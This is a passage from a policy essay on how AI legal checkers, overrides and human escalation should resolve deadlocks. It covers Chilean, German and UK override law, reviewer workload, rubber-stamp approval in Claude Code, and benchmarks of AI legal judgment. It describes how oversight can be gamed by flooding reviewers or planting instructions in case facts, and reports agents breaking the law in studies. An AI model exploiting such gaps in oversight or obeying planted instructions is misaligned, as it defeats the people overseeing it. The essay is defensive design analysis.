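Chile has an override specifically for legal objections. Its comptroller general's office, founded in 1927, reviews government decrees before they take effect. The founding law made the office independent of all the ministries, and another decree soon gave it power to review both legality and constitutionality (Diario Constitucional, 2021). The same decree provided for *insistence*, a procedure that lets the president put a decree into effect despite the comptroller's objection.

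Under article 99 of the current constitution, the comptroller either registers a decree or returns it with an objection. The president can then withdraw the decree, correct it or insist on it. To insist, the president needs the signature of every minister. The comptroller must then let the decree take effect and send a copy to the Chamber of Deputies. Ministers are jointly responsible for acts they sign together, so each has a reason to read the objection.

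If the comptroller finds the decree unconstitutional, the president cannot insist and can only accept the objection or take the dispute to the Constitutional Tribunal within ten days. The president also cannot insist on a decree with the force of law, or on a decree promulgating a law in words that differ from those the legislature approved.

This gives a lot of power to whoever classifies the objection. Articles 6 and 7 of the constitution require public bodies to act within the law, so a comptroller could present almost any illegality as a breach of the constitution. A legal checker might similarly overuse a category of blocks that nobody may override. Its designers would need to define that category narrowly, and someone outside the dispute would need to review how the checker uses it.

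Jiménez (2023), in *La transformación en el guardián de la legalidad administrativa*, studies how the comptroller's office became an important guardian of administrative legality between 1943 and 1970. Salvador Allende became president in 1970. His government took control of private factories, partly under a 1932 decree-law, and the comptroller objected that a number of the takeovers were illegal. Allende and his ministers responded with decrees of insistence. Earlier presidents had also issued such decrees, but Allende used them to advance one of the most disputed parts of his programme.

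The takeovers went into effect, and any political penalty had to come later. Allende's opponents had a majority in the Chamber of Deputies and could accuse ministers, but they lacked the two-thirds of the Senate needed to remove the president. When the Chamber suspended his interior minister, José Tohá, on other charges in January 1972, Allende moved him to the defence ministry. In August 1973 the Chamber passed a resolution accusing the government, among other things, of systematically violating the comptroller's rulings. The armed forces overthrew Allende less than three weeks later.

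Allende's defenders can fairly say that the law gave an elected president the power to insist and that he used it openly, though his critics can answer that the power was meant for exceptions. Either way, insistence moved a legal dispute into politics when Chile's political institutions could not settle it. This risk is a serious weakness in any override that relies on notifying a legislature.

Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship replaced the checker instead of overriding him. In December 1977 the comptroller, Héctor Humeres, objected to the decree calling a national vote of support for the regime. The government retired him and appointed a minister in his place, who approved the decree. Conditions on an override restrain a ruler only if replacing the checker is harder than meeting them.

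### The German duty to object

Under German law, every civil servant acts as a legal checker. Section 63 of the Federal Civil Service Act makes federal officials personally responsible for the lawfulness of what they do at work. An official who doubts the legality of an order must promptly tell their immediate superior. If the superior upholds the order and the doubts remain, the official must go to the next superior up. If that person confirms the order, the official must carry it out and is free of personal responsibility. The official can demand the confirmation in writing. A similar provision applies to state and local civil servants.

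The official must not obey even a confirmed order if the required conduct would violate human dignity, or if that conduct is a crime or a regulatory offence and the official can recognise it as one. The Soldiers Act similarly forbids soldiers from obeying an order that would involve committing a crime.

The law also covers emergencies. If the superior demands immediate action because of imminent danger and there is no time to get a decision from the next level, the official must obey at once, subject to the same exceptions. In the flood case, a German official with doubts about the agency's powers would therefore open the gate. An AI agent could contact a more senior person within seconds, so it would need the emergency rule less often, but would still need it if nobody answered.

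The German procedure does not require notice of an official's objection to anyone outside the ministry, so the public may never learn of it. The main protections are the superior's responsibility and the subordinate's refusal to commit recognisable offences.

| | United Kingdom | Chile | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who objects | Accounting officer | Comptroller general | Any civil servant |
| Who can insist | Minister in charge of the department | President with every minister | Immediate superior, then the next one up |
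| Who is told | Parliament's committees and auditor, usually the public | Chamber of Deputies | Nobody outside the hierarchy |
| Limit on insisting | No permission for unlawful action | No insistence on unconstitutional decrees | No obedience for recognisable offences or violations of human dignity |

All three countries exclude some orders from the override, and they let a permitted order take effect without a waiting period. In the benefits case, the households could therefore lose a month's rent before a committee or a judge had read the objection. An override for AI agents could require some days' notice when the harm would be hard to reverse. A two-week delay would harm the ministry far less than an eviction would harm a household, and an exception for imminent danger would let the flood order take effect immediately.

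### The democratic case for an override

Elected politicians have a mandate that a checker lacks. The Institute for Government argues that ministers in a democracy should be free to overrule unelected officials, as long as they do so openly, so that Parliament and the public can hold the right person to account. The September 2026 letter to ministers goes further and bases the government's freedom to act on its majority in the House of Commons.

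This argument is strong when the objection concerns value for money, because voters can elect a government that wants to spend a lot on comfortable trains. It is weaker when the objection is that an order breaks a statute, because an elected legislature passed the statute. A minister who thinks the law is bad can ask that legislature to change it. The argument is somewhat stronger when the law is unclear, especially in systems that give the executive some authority to interpret it.

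In evidence to a parliamentary committee in May 2023, Ferry, Murphie and Midgley argued that the system of directions should be extended only to objections whose cause is clear and within a civil servant's competence, and should not be used as a veto over bad policy. This is a reason for a legal checker to block orders only for specific breaches of law, not because a policy seems unwise. A minister who received fewer and better objections would also have less excuse for signing overrides without reading them.

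In an emergency, the practical argument seems stronger to me than the democratic one. A checker will sometimes be wrong, and an override can correct the error immediately. If the checker has misread the agency's powers in the flood case, a director can sign an override within minutes and save the town. A court could give a more authoritative answer, but probably not before the flood reached the town.

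### Replacing the human subordinate

An AI checker would improve on the accounting officer in one respect, since it has no career to protect and could object whenever it had concerns, however unpopular that made it. Prospect reports that asking for a direction may limit a permanent secretary's career, while ministers rarely suffer even when their directions turn out badly. It lists large projects, including a £10 billion computer programme for the National Health Service, where officials had clear concerns but nobody requested a direction.

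If the checker can object with little effort, ministers may start signing overrides routinely. Suppose a ministry's agents receive 10,000 orders a month that need legal review. If the checker blocks one per cent and the ministry insists on half of those, a minister would have to sign fifty overrides a month. A parliamentary committee used to fewer than three a year could not examine them properly. Grouping similar orders and reserving the minister's signature for serious ones would help, but a ministry could then hide a bad order in a large group. HM Treasury requires a direction to specify the expenditure it covers and rules out directions that authorise blanket departures from the standards. An override for AI agents needs the same restriction.

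The official's personal liability is harder to replace. A German official who stays silent remains fully responsible for an unlawful act, and so has a personal interest in objecting and getting the order confirmed in writing. A signed confirmation relieves the official of that responsibility. An AI agent has no responsibility to transfer, so the law has to create liability for the person who signs. Otherwise the form may record who gave the order without making anyone liable for it.

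Even the British transfer is mainly political. The minister answers to Parliament, though courts can still stop the action or declare it unlawful. Ferry and colleagues point out that the system depends on functioning committees and a majority willing to scrutinise the government. A prime minister with a large, loyal majority may have little to fear from a published letter.

Human subordinates can also resist after the override. A permanent secretary can resign, and a clerk can leak the order. An agent that obeys every valid signature removes these last obstacles. A human civil service can leave some refusals to its officials' conscience, but an agent's designers have to decide explicitly which orders it will refuse regardless of who signs.

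Designers can't simply copy the German exception. It applies when the subordinate can recognise that an order involves an offence, and a capable AI system would recognise far more offences than an ordinary clerk. The exception also includes regulatory offences, which in Germany can be as minor as illegal parking, so an agent applying it literally might refuse to let an ambulance service stop somewhere briefly without authority. A better exception would cover only serious crimes and grave violations of rights, and would apply only when the checker was confident that the order involved one.

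### Signatures and immunity

A signature deters abuse only if the person signing expects consequences. Suppose losing office would be ten times as bad for a minister as giving up a policy. On a simple calculation, she will sign if she thinks the chance of losing office is below one in ten. If she expects immunity or a pardon, and her party will protect her job, she risks very little by signing.

A conditional override is a weaker deterrent when the order itself would remove the consequences. A leader who successfully uses AI agents to occupy the capital may afterwards control the courts and the legislature that would have punished him for his signature. Since punishment becomes less likely the more completely the unlawful order succeeds, the override deters least when the stakes are highest.

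Requiring several signatures helps if some of the signers can refuse. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the solicitor general then carried out the order. But the refusals made the conflict public and helped turn Congress against Nixon. Chile's requirement that every minister sign creates similar opportunities for refusal. A president who can replace ministers can eventually assemble a willing cabinet, though this takes time and people will notice.

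The agent should at least reject the general's own signature as an override for the troop order, because a general is not the institution. Requiring the defence minister's confirmation would stop a general acting alone, but not a defence minister who was part of the plot or a president who ordered the coup himself. The only protection against them inside a default-allow system is a category of orders that no signature can release.

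## Escalation: people outside the dispute decide

Under escalation, if the ministry insists on the benefits order after the checker blocks it, the agent sends the case to the human reviewers and follows their decision.

An escalation rule is incomplete unless it specifies who receives the case, what they see, how long they have, and what the agent does in the meantime, which is the *interim rule*. One ministry might send the case to the minister's deputy, give him five minutes and let the agent suspend the payments while he reads. Another might send it to a judge and keep paying the households until she rules. Both could claim to use escalation, but the first is really using default-allow.

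### Who receives the case

The quickest person to escalate to is a superior in the same institution, who knows the work and can correct a subordinate's mistake within minutes. Germany uses superiors this way when members of the public object to official decisions. Under its code of administrative court procedure (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *VwGO*, 2026), the next higher authority usually reviews whether a decision was lawful and sensible before anyone can ask a court to annul it. But this review gets weaker near the top of the hierarchy. If the next higher authority is a ministry, the office that made the decision reviews it instead. Challenges to a ministry's own decisions normally go straight to court. The benefits order comes from a ministry, so hardly any superiors are left to review it.

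The ministry's lawyers and the minister's colleagues shouldn't be able to lift the block, because they are not outside the dispute. The lawyers know the statute well, but in the benefits case they wrote the interpretation that the checker rejected. Both groups are useful before escalation, because they may persuade the minister to withdraw her order.

*The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*, a Nextgov commentary by a former congressional chief of staff, argues that agencies must decide before deployment who may pause, override or suspend an AI system. That person should not have to go through several legal, procurement and managerial reviews once something has gone wrong. This is good advice for stopping a system, but releasing a blocked order is riskier. Many insiders should therefore be able to withdraw an order quickly, while only someone outside the dispute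 should be able to release one.

An American inspector general is a partial outsider who works inside an agency but reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general can demand documents and are experienced at finding out what officials did. But they mostly investigate and recommend, so a legislature would have to give them the power to decide a deadlock. The president can also remove them.

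A legislative committee is more independent of the ministry and has a democratic mandate. But its members tend to vote with their parties, which makes it a poor judge of what a statute means. It also may not meet for weeks. It is better suited to learning about deadlocks and changing the law that caused them.

| Recipient | Likely speed | Outside the dispute? | Power to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
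| Superior | Minutes | No | Yes |
| Institution's lawyers | Hours | No | Usually advice only |
| Inspector general | Weeks | Partly | Only under a new law |
| Legislative committee | Weeks or months | Yes, but its majority may support the government | Rarely without the full legislature |
| Court | Months, or hours for an interim order | Yes | Yes |

A court is the natural place to send the benefits order, since the dispute is about what a statute means. A court also has the authority to settle the question for later cases. But courts usually wait for somebody to sue. American federal courts decide only real disputes between parties with something at stake, and a checker's operator probably would not qualify. The simplest solution is a statute that lets the institution apply to have a block lifted. The institution wants to act, so it has good reason to file promptly.

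If there were dozens of deadlocks a day, no court could hear them all. A standing panel of lawyers with fixed terms could take the ordinary cases, and either side could appeal to a court. The panel's members would need protection from dismissal and a budget outside the institution's control. Even then, some might side with people planning a coup.

### What the reviewers see

At a minimum, the reviewers need the order, the legal provision the checker relied on, the checker's reasons and the institution's reply. They also need some facts from outside the institution, because a ministry that told the checker the disputed payments were duplicates will tell the reviewers the same thing.

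A US bill addresses this problem for weapons. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), three members of the House introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. A reviewer of the benefits order could similarly read the original files of fifty randomly chosen households. That would take about a day and show whether the payments were duplicates.

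Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) points out that military AI usually consists of several layered and sometimes interdependent systems, so it is a mistake to regulate it as a single weapon. A reviewer who sees only the last system's output may therefore not know where an error arose. The file should show which system or person supplied each important fact.

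The households have no say in a dispute between a ministry and a checker. The checker may have found a legal fault, but it doesn't represent them and may have no information showing that suspension would make some of them lose their homes. German courts can tell people with the same interest to appoint a common representative if more than twenty of them take part in a case without a lawyer and their numbers would disrupt it. One advocate could speak for 40,000 households in the same way.

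Secrecy is harder to deal with. The general in the troop case will say that his evidence of foreign infiltration is too sensitive to share. If the reviewers lack security clearance, they can only trust him or refuse him. Military deadlocks therefore need reviewers who have clearance before the order arrives.

### What the agent does meanwhile

The interim rule often determines the outcome in practice. If the agent suspends the payments and the court takes four months, some households will win their case after losing their homes. In the flood case, there may be nothing left to decide after two hours.

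German administrative law has an unusually clear interim rule. Under section 80 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure, an objection or court action against an official decision suspends that decision. A shopkeeper whom the city orders to close can normally stay open by filing an objection, without first showing that she will probably win.

However, a challenge does not suspend demands for taxes and public charges, urgent police measures, or decisions that other statutes exempt. The authority can also order immediate enforcement in a particular case if the public interest or a party's overriding interest requires it. It must then explain in writing why enforcement can't wait. It may skip this explanation if there is imminent danger, for example to life, health or property, and it expressly labels its action an emergency measure.

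The person affected can ask the court to restore the suspension, even before suing. In urgent cases, the presiding judge can decide alone. The court can impose conditions, demand security, set a time limit, or order the authority to undo what it has already enforced. It can also change its interim decision later. If the first court rejects the challenge, the suspension normally ends three months after the deadline for giving reasons for an appeal.

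An AI agent could follow much the same rule, with the checker's block in place of the citizen's objection. In the benefits case, the households would keep receiving their money unless the ministry explained why it couldn't wait for a ruling. Repeating that its reading of the statute was correct wouldn't be enough. In the flood case, the agency could declare an emergency and open the gate at once.

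The general would declare an emergency too. The German rule lets the authority behind a decision also order its immediate enforcement, and relies on a court to correct abuses. Correcting them afterwards works for a shop closure, but not for an occupation of the capital. An AI agent's emergency exception should therefore cover only harm that somebody can repair or compensate later, such as flooded farmland. Orders to use force at home should wait until someone outside the general's chain of command confirms them.

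Legislatures can also reverse the normal rule for a whole class of people. Under the German asylum law quoted in LawEuro's *Chapter 9. Court proceedings. Asylum Act (Germany)*, a court action suspends a decision only in listed cases. German social courts, which hear many welfare disputes under a separate code, often let a cut in benefits take effect while the recipient challenges it. The households in the benefits case might therefore do worse under these exceptions than under the general rule. Governments have reasons for the exceptions, including the cost of payments they may never recover. But asylum seekers and welfare recipients have little political influence, and a legislature could easily choose an interim rule for AI agents that gave the least protection to the people who most needed it.

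The agent can sometimes carry out part of an order, or take precautions, while it waits for a decision. It could keep paying existing recipients while the ministry stopped accepting new claims on the disputed ground. In the flood case, it could warn the farmers and have them move their livestock while a judge read the file. These steps reduce the harm from either decision, provided the law clearly allows them. The checker should review them too, because an institution might otherwise carry out most of a blocked order as "preparations".

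### When nobody answers

A deadline is of little use unless the designers also decide what happens when it passes. If the block lifts when reviewers don't answer in time, the institution benefits from overloading them or sending them a 9,000-page file on a Friday evening. If the block stays in place, a reviewer can defeat a lawful policy by ignoring it, without ever giving a reason.

Under German law, an authority's silence counts as neither approval nor refusal. If the authority fails to decide an objection within a reasonable time and has no good reason for the delay, the person who objected can take the case to court. They normally have to wait three months, though less in special circumstances. If the authority does have a good reason, the court pauses the case and sets a new deadline.

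Escalation works only while there is another reviewer to turn to. Suppose an agency gives an order at noon to open the floodgate, the gate has to open by 14:00, and the checker blocks the order at 12:01. A duty judge could have until 12:45 to decide, and a second judge until 13:15. That leaves 45 minutes to warn the farms and start the machinery. If neither judge answers, the agent needs a final default. Here it should open the gate, because flood damage to fields is easier to repair than flood damage to a town. For the troop order, the final default should be to keep the units in their barracks.

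Institutions can also create urgency. An agency that has known about the flood risk for three days might wait until the last minute to give the order so that nobody has time to review it. The reviewers should be able to ask when the agency first knew. They can't punish the delay by letting the town flood, but they can report the responsible official and require earlier notice next time.

### How many reviewers it takes

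Escalation can require many reviewers. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 orders a day, the checker blocks one per cent of them, and the institution insists every time. Reviewers then receive 100 cases a day. If each case takes two hours, that is 200 hours of work, which requires 25 people reviewing for eight hours each. If the checker blocks five per cent, the work requires 125 people.

These are low estimates. If the agent works seven days a week and the reviewers work five, 35 reviewers are needed instead of 25, without allowing for holidays or illness. The team also needs spare capacity to clear backlogs. Suppose 25 reviewers can clear exactly 100 cases a day, and one day the checker blocks 500 orders, leaving them 400 cases behind. If the rate then returns to 100 a day, they never catch up. Thirty reviewers could clear 120 cases a day and eliminate the backlog in twenty days.

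A government that employs thousands of lawyers can afford 35 reviewers, if the cases are worth the cost. It can also reduce the number of cases, without loosening the check, by grouping those that raise the same legal question. The benefits order affects 40,000 households but raises one legal question, so the reviewers should answer it once. Grouping makes each answer more important, because a mistake affects every case in the group.

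### The San Francisco power cut

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, showed what can happen when many machines request help at once. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected up to 130,000 customers and that videos showed Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo is a sister company of Google.

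Waymo gave its own account in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human to confirm before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. Because so many lights failed together, confirmation requests rose sharply and a backlog formed. In some cases, the slow responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo then paused its service, had the cars pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

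The company doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the delays, so it is hard to tell how much of the congestion the backlog caused. The power cut had already jammed much of the city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that mobile phone networks also failed, which may have made it harder for the cars to reach anyone.

Legal deadlocks could arrive in a similar rush. If a court gives a surprising judgment, the checker may start blocking every order of a certain type, across every ministry, within hours. Staffing for an average day won't help much, so the reviewers need a plan for surges, including who joins them and which cases they read first.

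The sequence in which the reviewers read the cases may matter too. According to a comment published by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, some of the taxis blocked other taxis, so the operators might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if a system treats each car as a separate problem. Official orders can also depend on each other. For example, an agency may be unable to evacuate a hospital until the reviewers release an order to open a road.

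Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It responded to the power cut by changing them, and is giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That seems reasonable for traffic lights, where the company already knows what a car should do, but it would be a dangerous way to clear a backlog of legal deadlocks. If the agent carried out blocked orders whenever the queue got too long, a ministry could get a blocked order carried out by making the queue longer.

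### Approval by habit

Reviewers can also keep up by no longer reading what they approve. The best recent figures come from software development, where coding agents ask their users for permission to run commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

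The same announcement describes a more worrying experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests.

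Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated alternative to human approval, and the testers had no codebase of their own to protect. A lawyer deciding whether 40,000 households should lose their income would presumably take more care. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that the same kind of person gets worse at the same task after enough repetition.

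Users paid more attention when the agent showed them a whole plan, and rejected 39 per cent of plans. A plan covers more than a single command, comes up for approval less often, and is easier to understand. This supports sending reviewers a few complete cases instead of many fragments.

Habit could also make reviewers too strict. Claude Code's users saw mostly harmless commands, while a legal reviewer sees only orders that the checker has already blocked. If most blocks turn out to be correct, a tired reviewer may start upholding all of them, and escalation becomes default-deny. Managers cannot tell from a high or low approval rate whether reviewers are acting from habit or good judgment. They could test for habit by occasionally inserting old cases that a court has already decided, provided that the agent never acts on the answers.

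Claude Code also has a published deadlock rule. In *auto mode*, a second model reviews many of the agent's actions before they run. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, if this model blocks an action three times in a row or twenty times in total, the software goes back to asking the user. Users cannot change these thresholds. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. If nobody is available to ask, the action does not run, and the agent continues with its other work.

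This clearly answers the problem of silence, and the limit on repeated blocks prevents an endless loop between the two models. Anthropic explains that repeated blocks usually mean the reviewing model lacks information about the user's systems, which the user can often supply. But the user also gave the agent its task. A ministry that copied this design would send blocked orders back to the officials who issued them, and those officials would learn that after three refusals they could make the decision themselves.

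### Targets that outrun the reviewers

Military targeting is the clearest current case of human review under extreme time pressure. A bipartisan group of House members held a hearing on the subject on September 16, 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three research institutions. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

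The American campaign against Iran gives an idea of the speed. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that the Pentagon's AI and data systems had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Stanley presented these figures as a success. According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, the campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, and the main targeting system, Maven, can now handle 5,000 targets in a day.

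At two hours per case, reviewing every strike in the campaign would have taken about 86 full-time reviewers on an average day, which an army could supply. Reviewing 5,000 targets in a day would take 1,250. Most targets wouldn't cause a legal deadlock, but the gap between 86 and 1,250 shows how hard it would be to staff for the busiest day.

The military's position, as Admiral Brad Cooper stated it in March 2026, is that humans will always make the final decision to shoot. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes his statement and describes an earlier demonstration in which twenty people using Maven did work that had required 2,000 in 2003. If twenty people shared 5,000 targets a day, each would have 250, or less than six minutes per target even working around the clock. The journalist Katrina Manson, whose reporting GZERO Media (2026) summarises, says that commanders' ability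 to verify or cross-check targets is quietly eroding.

The July bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of AI weapons. An official who approves a target every few seconds might satisfy that wording. The requirement to check targets against a source without AI would be stricter, because an official can't meet it just by pressing a button. It would also slow the campaign, and commanders will object that the enemy has no such rule. The delay matters less in a legal deadlock, because the checker has already found a specific problem with one order, and the army can usually attack other targets while someone looks into it.

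### Deciding in advance

Some emergencies are predictable enough for reviewers to answer the legal question in advance. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes something similar for autonomous weapons, modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want in case they become unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", responsible people would authorise certain future actions while they had time to think and consult experts.

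Devitt has in mind systems that act too fast for people to follow, systems so slow that people lose concentration, and large groups of systems that act at once. Before signing a directive, commanders would study the system in simulations. They would slow down a fast system, such as a defence against cyberattacks, to examine each decision, and speed up a slow one, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol. She leaves the specific legal requirements and limits to whoever writes each directive.

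The method suits the flood order well. In the dry season, the agency could ask a court whether it may flood the farmland when the river reaches a certain height and the forecast puts the town at risk. The court could hear the farmers, settle their compensation and require the agency to warn them. When a flood threatened, the checker would only have to confirm the forecast and the river level, preferably using gauges that another body runs.

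Software already uses a simple form of advance authorisation. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, Claude Code's reviewing model blocks some actions, such as writing to a team's cloud storage, until someone lists the destination as trusted. The guide also describes how to require human approval for chosen actions even when the list would allow them. An institution could similarly approve routine orders in advance and still send the most serious ones to a person every time, as long as the reviewers, not the institution, controlled the list.

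The medical comparison has an important weakness. Unlike a patient's directive, which concerns the patient's own body, a general's directive concerns other people, who have not agreed to it. That is a reason for a court or legislature to approve the directive, and to hear from the affected people where possible. Each directive also needs an expiry date, because a town may build houses on the farmland or the legislature may change the agency's powers.

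An advance directive with vague conditions would not prevent misuse. If it let the army send autonomous units to the capital "in case of foreign infiltration", it would give the general in the troop case the authority he wanted, since he is the one alleging the infiltration. Nobody could specify such an emergency as precisely as a river level. For orders like his, an advance directive should name the people who have to confirm the order, with enough deputies that at least one of them can be reached.

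## Wrongful blocks and wrongful approvals

A deadlock rule can go wrong in two ways. A *wrongful block* stops a lawful order, and a *wrongful approval* carries out an unlawful one. Default-deny leaves every wrongful block in place until someone lifts it, while default-allow turns some correct blocks into wrongful approvals. Escalation can lead to either error, because reviewers make mistakes too. Choosing between the rules therefore requires some idea of how often the checker is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

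### How well AI systems judge legality

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one of the hardest recent tests, gave thirteen models 413 questions on American law that practising attorneys had written around new sets of facts. The models could search the web and a database of court opinions, and had up to three hours per question. An answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion the attorneys had set and all its citations checked out. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9 per cent of the questions correctly, although it earned about 85 per cent of the available partial credit.

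A legality check is easier in one respect, because a checker that leaves out a supporting case may still reach the right verdict. But on average, the models missed at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria, which include the central legal conclusion, on 29.5 per cent of questions. They also did worse when they had to reconcile several or conflicting authorities, getting 20.4 per cent of those questions fully right compared with 29.9 per cent of the others. Many deadlocks will involve questions of that kind, since two competent readers have already disagreed.

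The models' scores fell by an average of 22.5 percentage points without search tools. A checker therefore needs to look up the law rather than rely on its memory, which is another reason to keep the institution from editing the texts the checker consults.

Developers released these models between February and June 2026, so newer ones may do better, though legal work as a whole is still difficult for them. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) ranks agents that complete legal tasks using documents and spreadsheets. On 19 November, Gemini 4 Argon led it with a pass rate of 27 per cent. Preparing a client's documents takes more than judging legality, so that figure probably understates how well a checker would do.

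Multiple-choice tests can overstate how well a model knows the law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 1,042 questions to fifteen models without internet access. The best model answered 90.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On written answers, no model scored above about 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, and only about half of the legal norms the models cited were correct. When a case is escalated, human reviewers will read the checker's reasons and may trust a wrong citation because it looks right.

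Test questions are also tidier than real orders. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that legal benchmarks use inputs that someone with legal skills has already prepared.

Another way to test a checker is to compare it with judges. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 American federal judges. Versions of the appeal differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes another of Posner's experiments, in which AI models and human judges decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. The models applied the rules consistently and without mistake, while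 the judges reached inconsistent results and made some errors.

This rigid rule-following is encouraging, but it could also cause wrongful blocks. Posner notes that law students apply rules rigidly too, and asks whether anyone would want them as judges. If courts sometimes bend a rule for fairness, a checker that never does will block orders that a court would uphold. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss an alternative in which an AI system judges legality by predicting what courts will do. It would have to learn to do this largely from judicial opinions, which often leave out part of the reasoning behind the decision.

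A checker could also be too lenient towards the state. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people about 25 legal situations, such as how many minutes a police traffic stop should take. The models' answers broadly tracked the human ones but varied less and tended to favour the government and companies. A checker with that bias would approve too many doubtful orders. The researchers gave the models no context and told them not to explain their reasoning, so a checker with a full file might behave differently.

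### The same order in different words

A checker should give the same answer when a ministry describes the same order differently. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), researchers asked three leading models 500 questions from cases that had divided American judges, repeating each question twenty times. The most stable model gave conflicting answers on 10.6 per cent of the questions and the least stable on 50.4 per cent. Those models are now old, and a case that splits a court may have no clear answer.

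*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), a newer study of easier cases, still finds some instability. It tested small open models on European human-rights cases. Rewording the question, without changing the facts or the legal authority, altered between 13.8 and 23.3 per cent of verdicts. A false note planted in the facts, telling the model to find a violation, changed between 18.5 and 41.4 per cent. The second result is more worrying because the institution usually supplies the facts. Larger models may resist such notes better, but a checker's designers should have to demonstrate that before anyone relies on the checker.

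The evidence on tone and emphasis is mixed. In *Framing Matters* (2026), telling the same facts differently, for example more vividly, reversed 28.6 per cent of the models' decisions on average. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports that emotional stories had almost no practical effect when models were applying rules, though they had small effects in some ambiguous and legal cases. Perhaps emotional stories sway models less when the rule is clear. If so, the checker will be least stable in disputes over loose rules, where it is most needed.

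Some errors recur on every run. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested rules with nested exceptions, such as "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. The researchers ran the seven failed cases ten more times each, and the model got all seventy runs wrong. When they rewrote the instructions to correct the mistake, wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model also wrongly accepted twenty ineligible cases, and its accuracy fell from 90 to 65 per cent.

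By April, most of the original failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. Simpson and his co-authors sell a competing system that applies rules using formal logic, so they have an interest in showing that language models are unreliable. Their point about silent updates still matters, because a test of the checker in March is weak evidence of how it will decide in June unless its operator keeps the same version or tests it again.

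### Knowing the law and obeying it

A model can know that an act is illegal and do it anyway, so studies of whether agents obey the law don't measure how accurate a legal checker would be. They do help explain why an agent needs one.

The Aithos Foundation tested eighteen models in a simulated business where they could send emails, make phone calls and manage customer records. Each of the ten scenarios concerned a provision of the EU's AI Act or data-protection regulation. In one, an executive tells the agent to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. The models complied with the law in 14 to 56 per cent of runs, depending on the model. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports that average compliance rose only from 31 to 44 per cent when the foundation told the models to follow EU law and gave them the relevant text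 and worked examples of the breaches to avoid. The best model then reached about 70 per cent.

The foundation designed the scenarios to tempt the agents, so these figures don't estimate how often agents break the law in ordinary use. A panel of AI models judged the runs, and the foundation corrected their verdicts with help from a compliance lawyer. One reader called the title misleading because the business itself orders the illegal act while also telling the agent to obey the law. The criticism is fair, but the conflicting instructions make the test more relevant here, because an institution that insists on a blocked order puts its agent in much the same position.

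The foundation also checked whether the models broke their own makers' usage policies. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 2 per cent of runs and Grok 4.3 in 79 per cent. These are raw scores from AI judges, and usage policies are often vague, but the wide range suggests that a developer can make an agent follow a set of rules much more closely than a customer can by writing instructions.

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) studied agents that nobody had ordered to break the law. Eleven models chose pictures for websites, merchandise and pitch decks from a set of 200. Half were in the public domain, and half were copyrighted stock photographs that looked similar. Each file's metadata included a notice of its copyright status, and an agent could always finish the task lawfully. The models' average violation rates ranged from 28 to 49 per cent. When the researchers told the models to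 respect copyright, the rates fell to between about 10 and 25 per cent.

The researchers gave similar tasks to 176 people without legal training. With neutral instructions, about 36 per cent chose a copyrighted picture, close to the rate for the better models. When they were told to respect copyright, their violation rates fell to between zero and 6.6 per cent.

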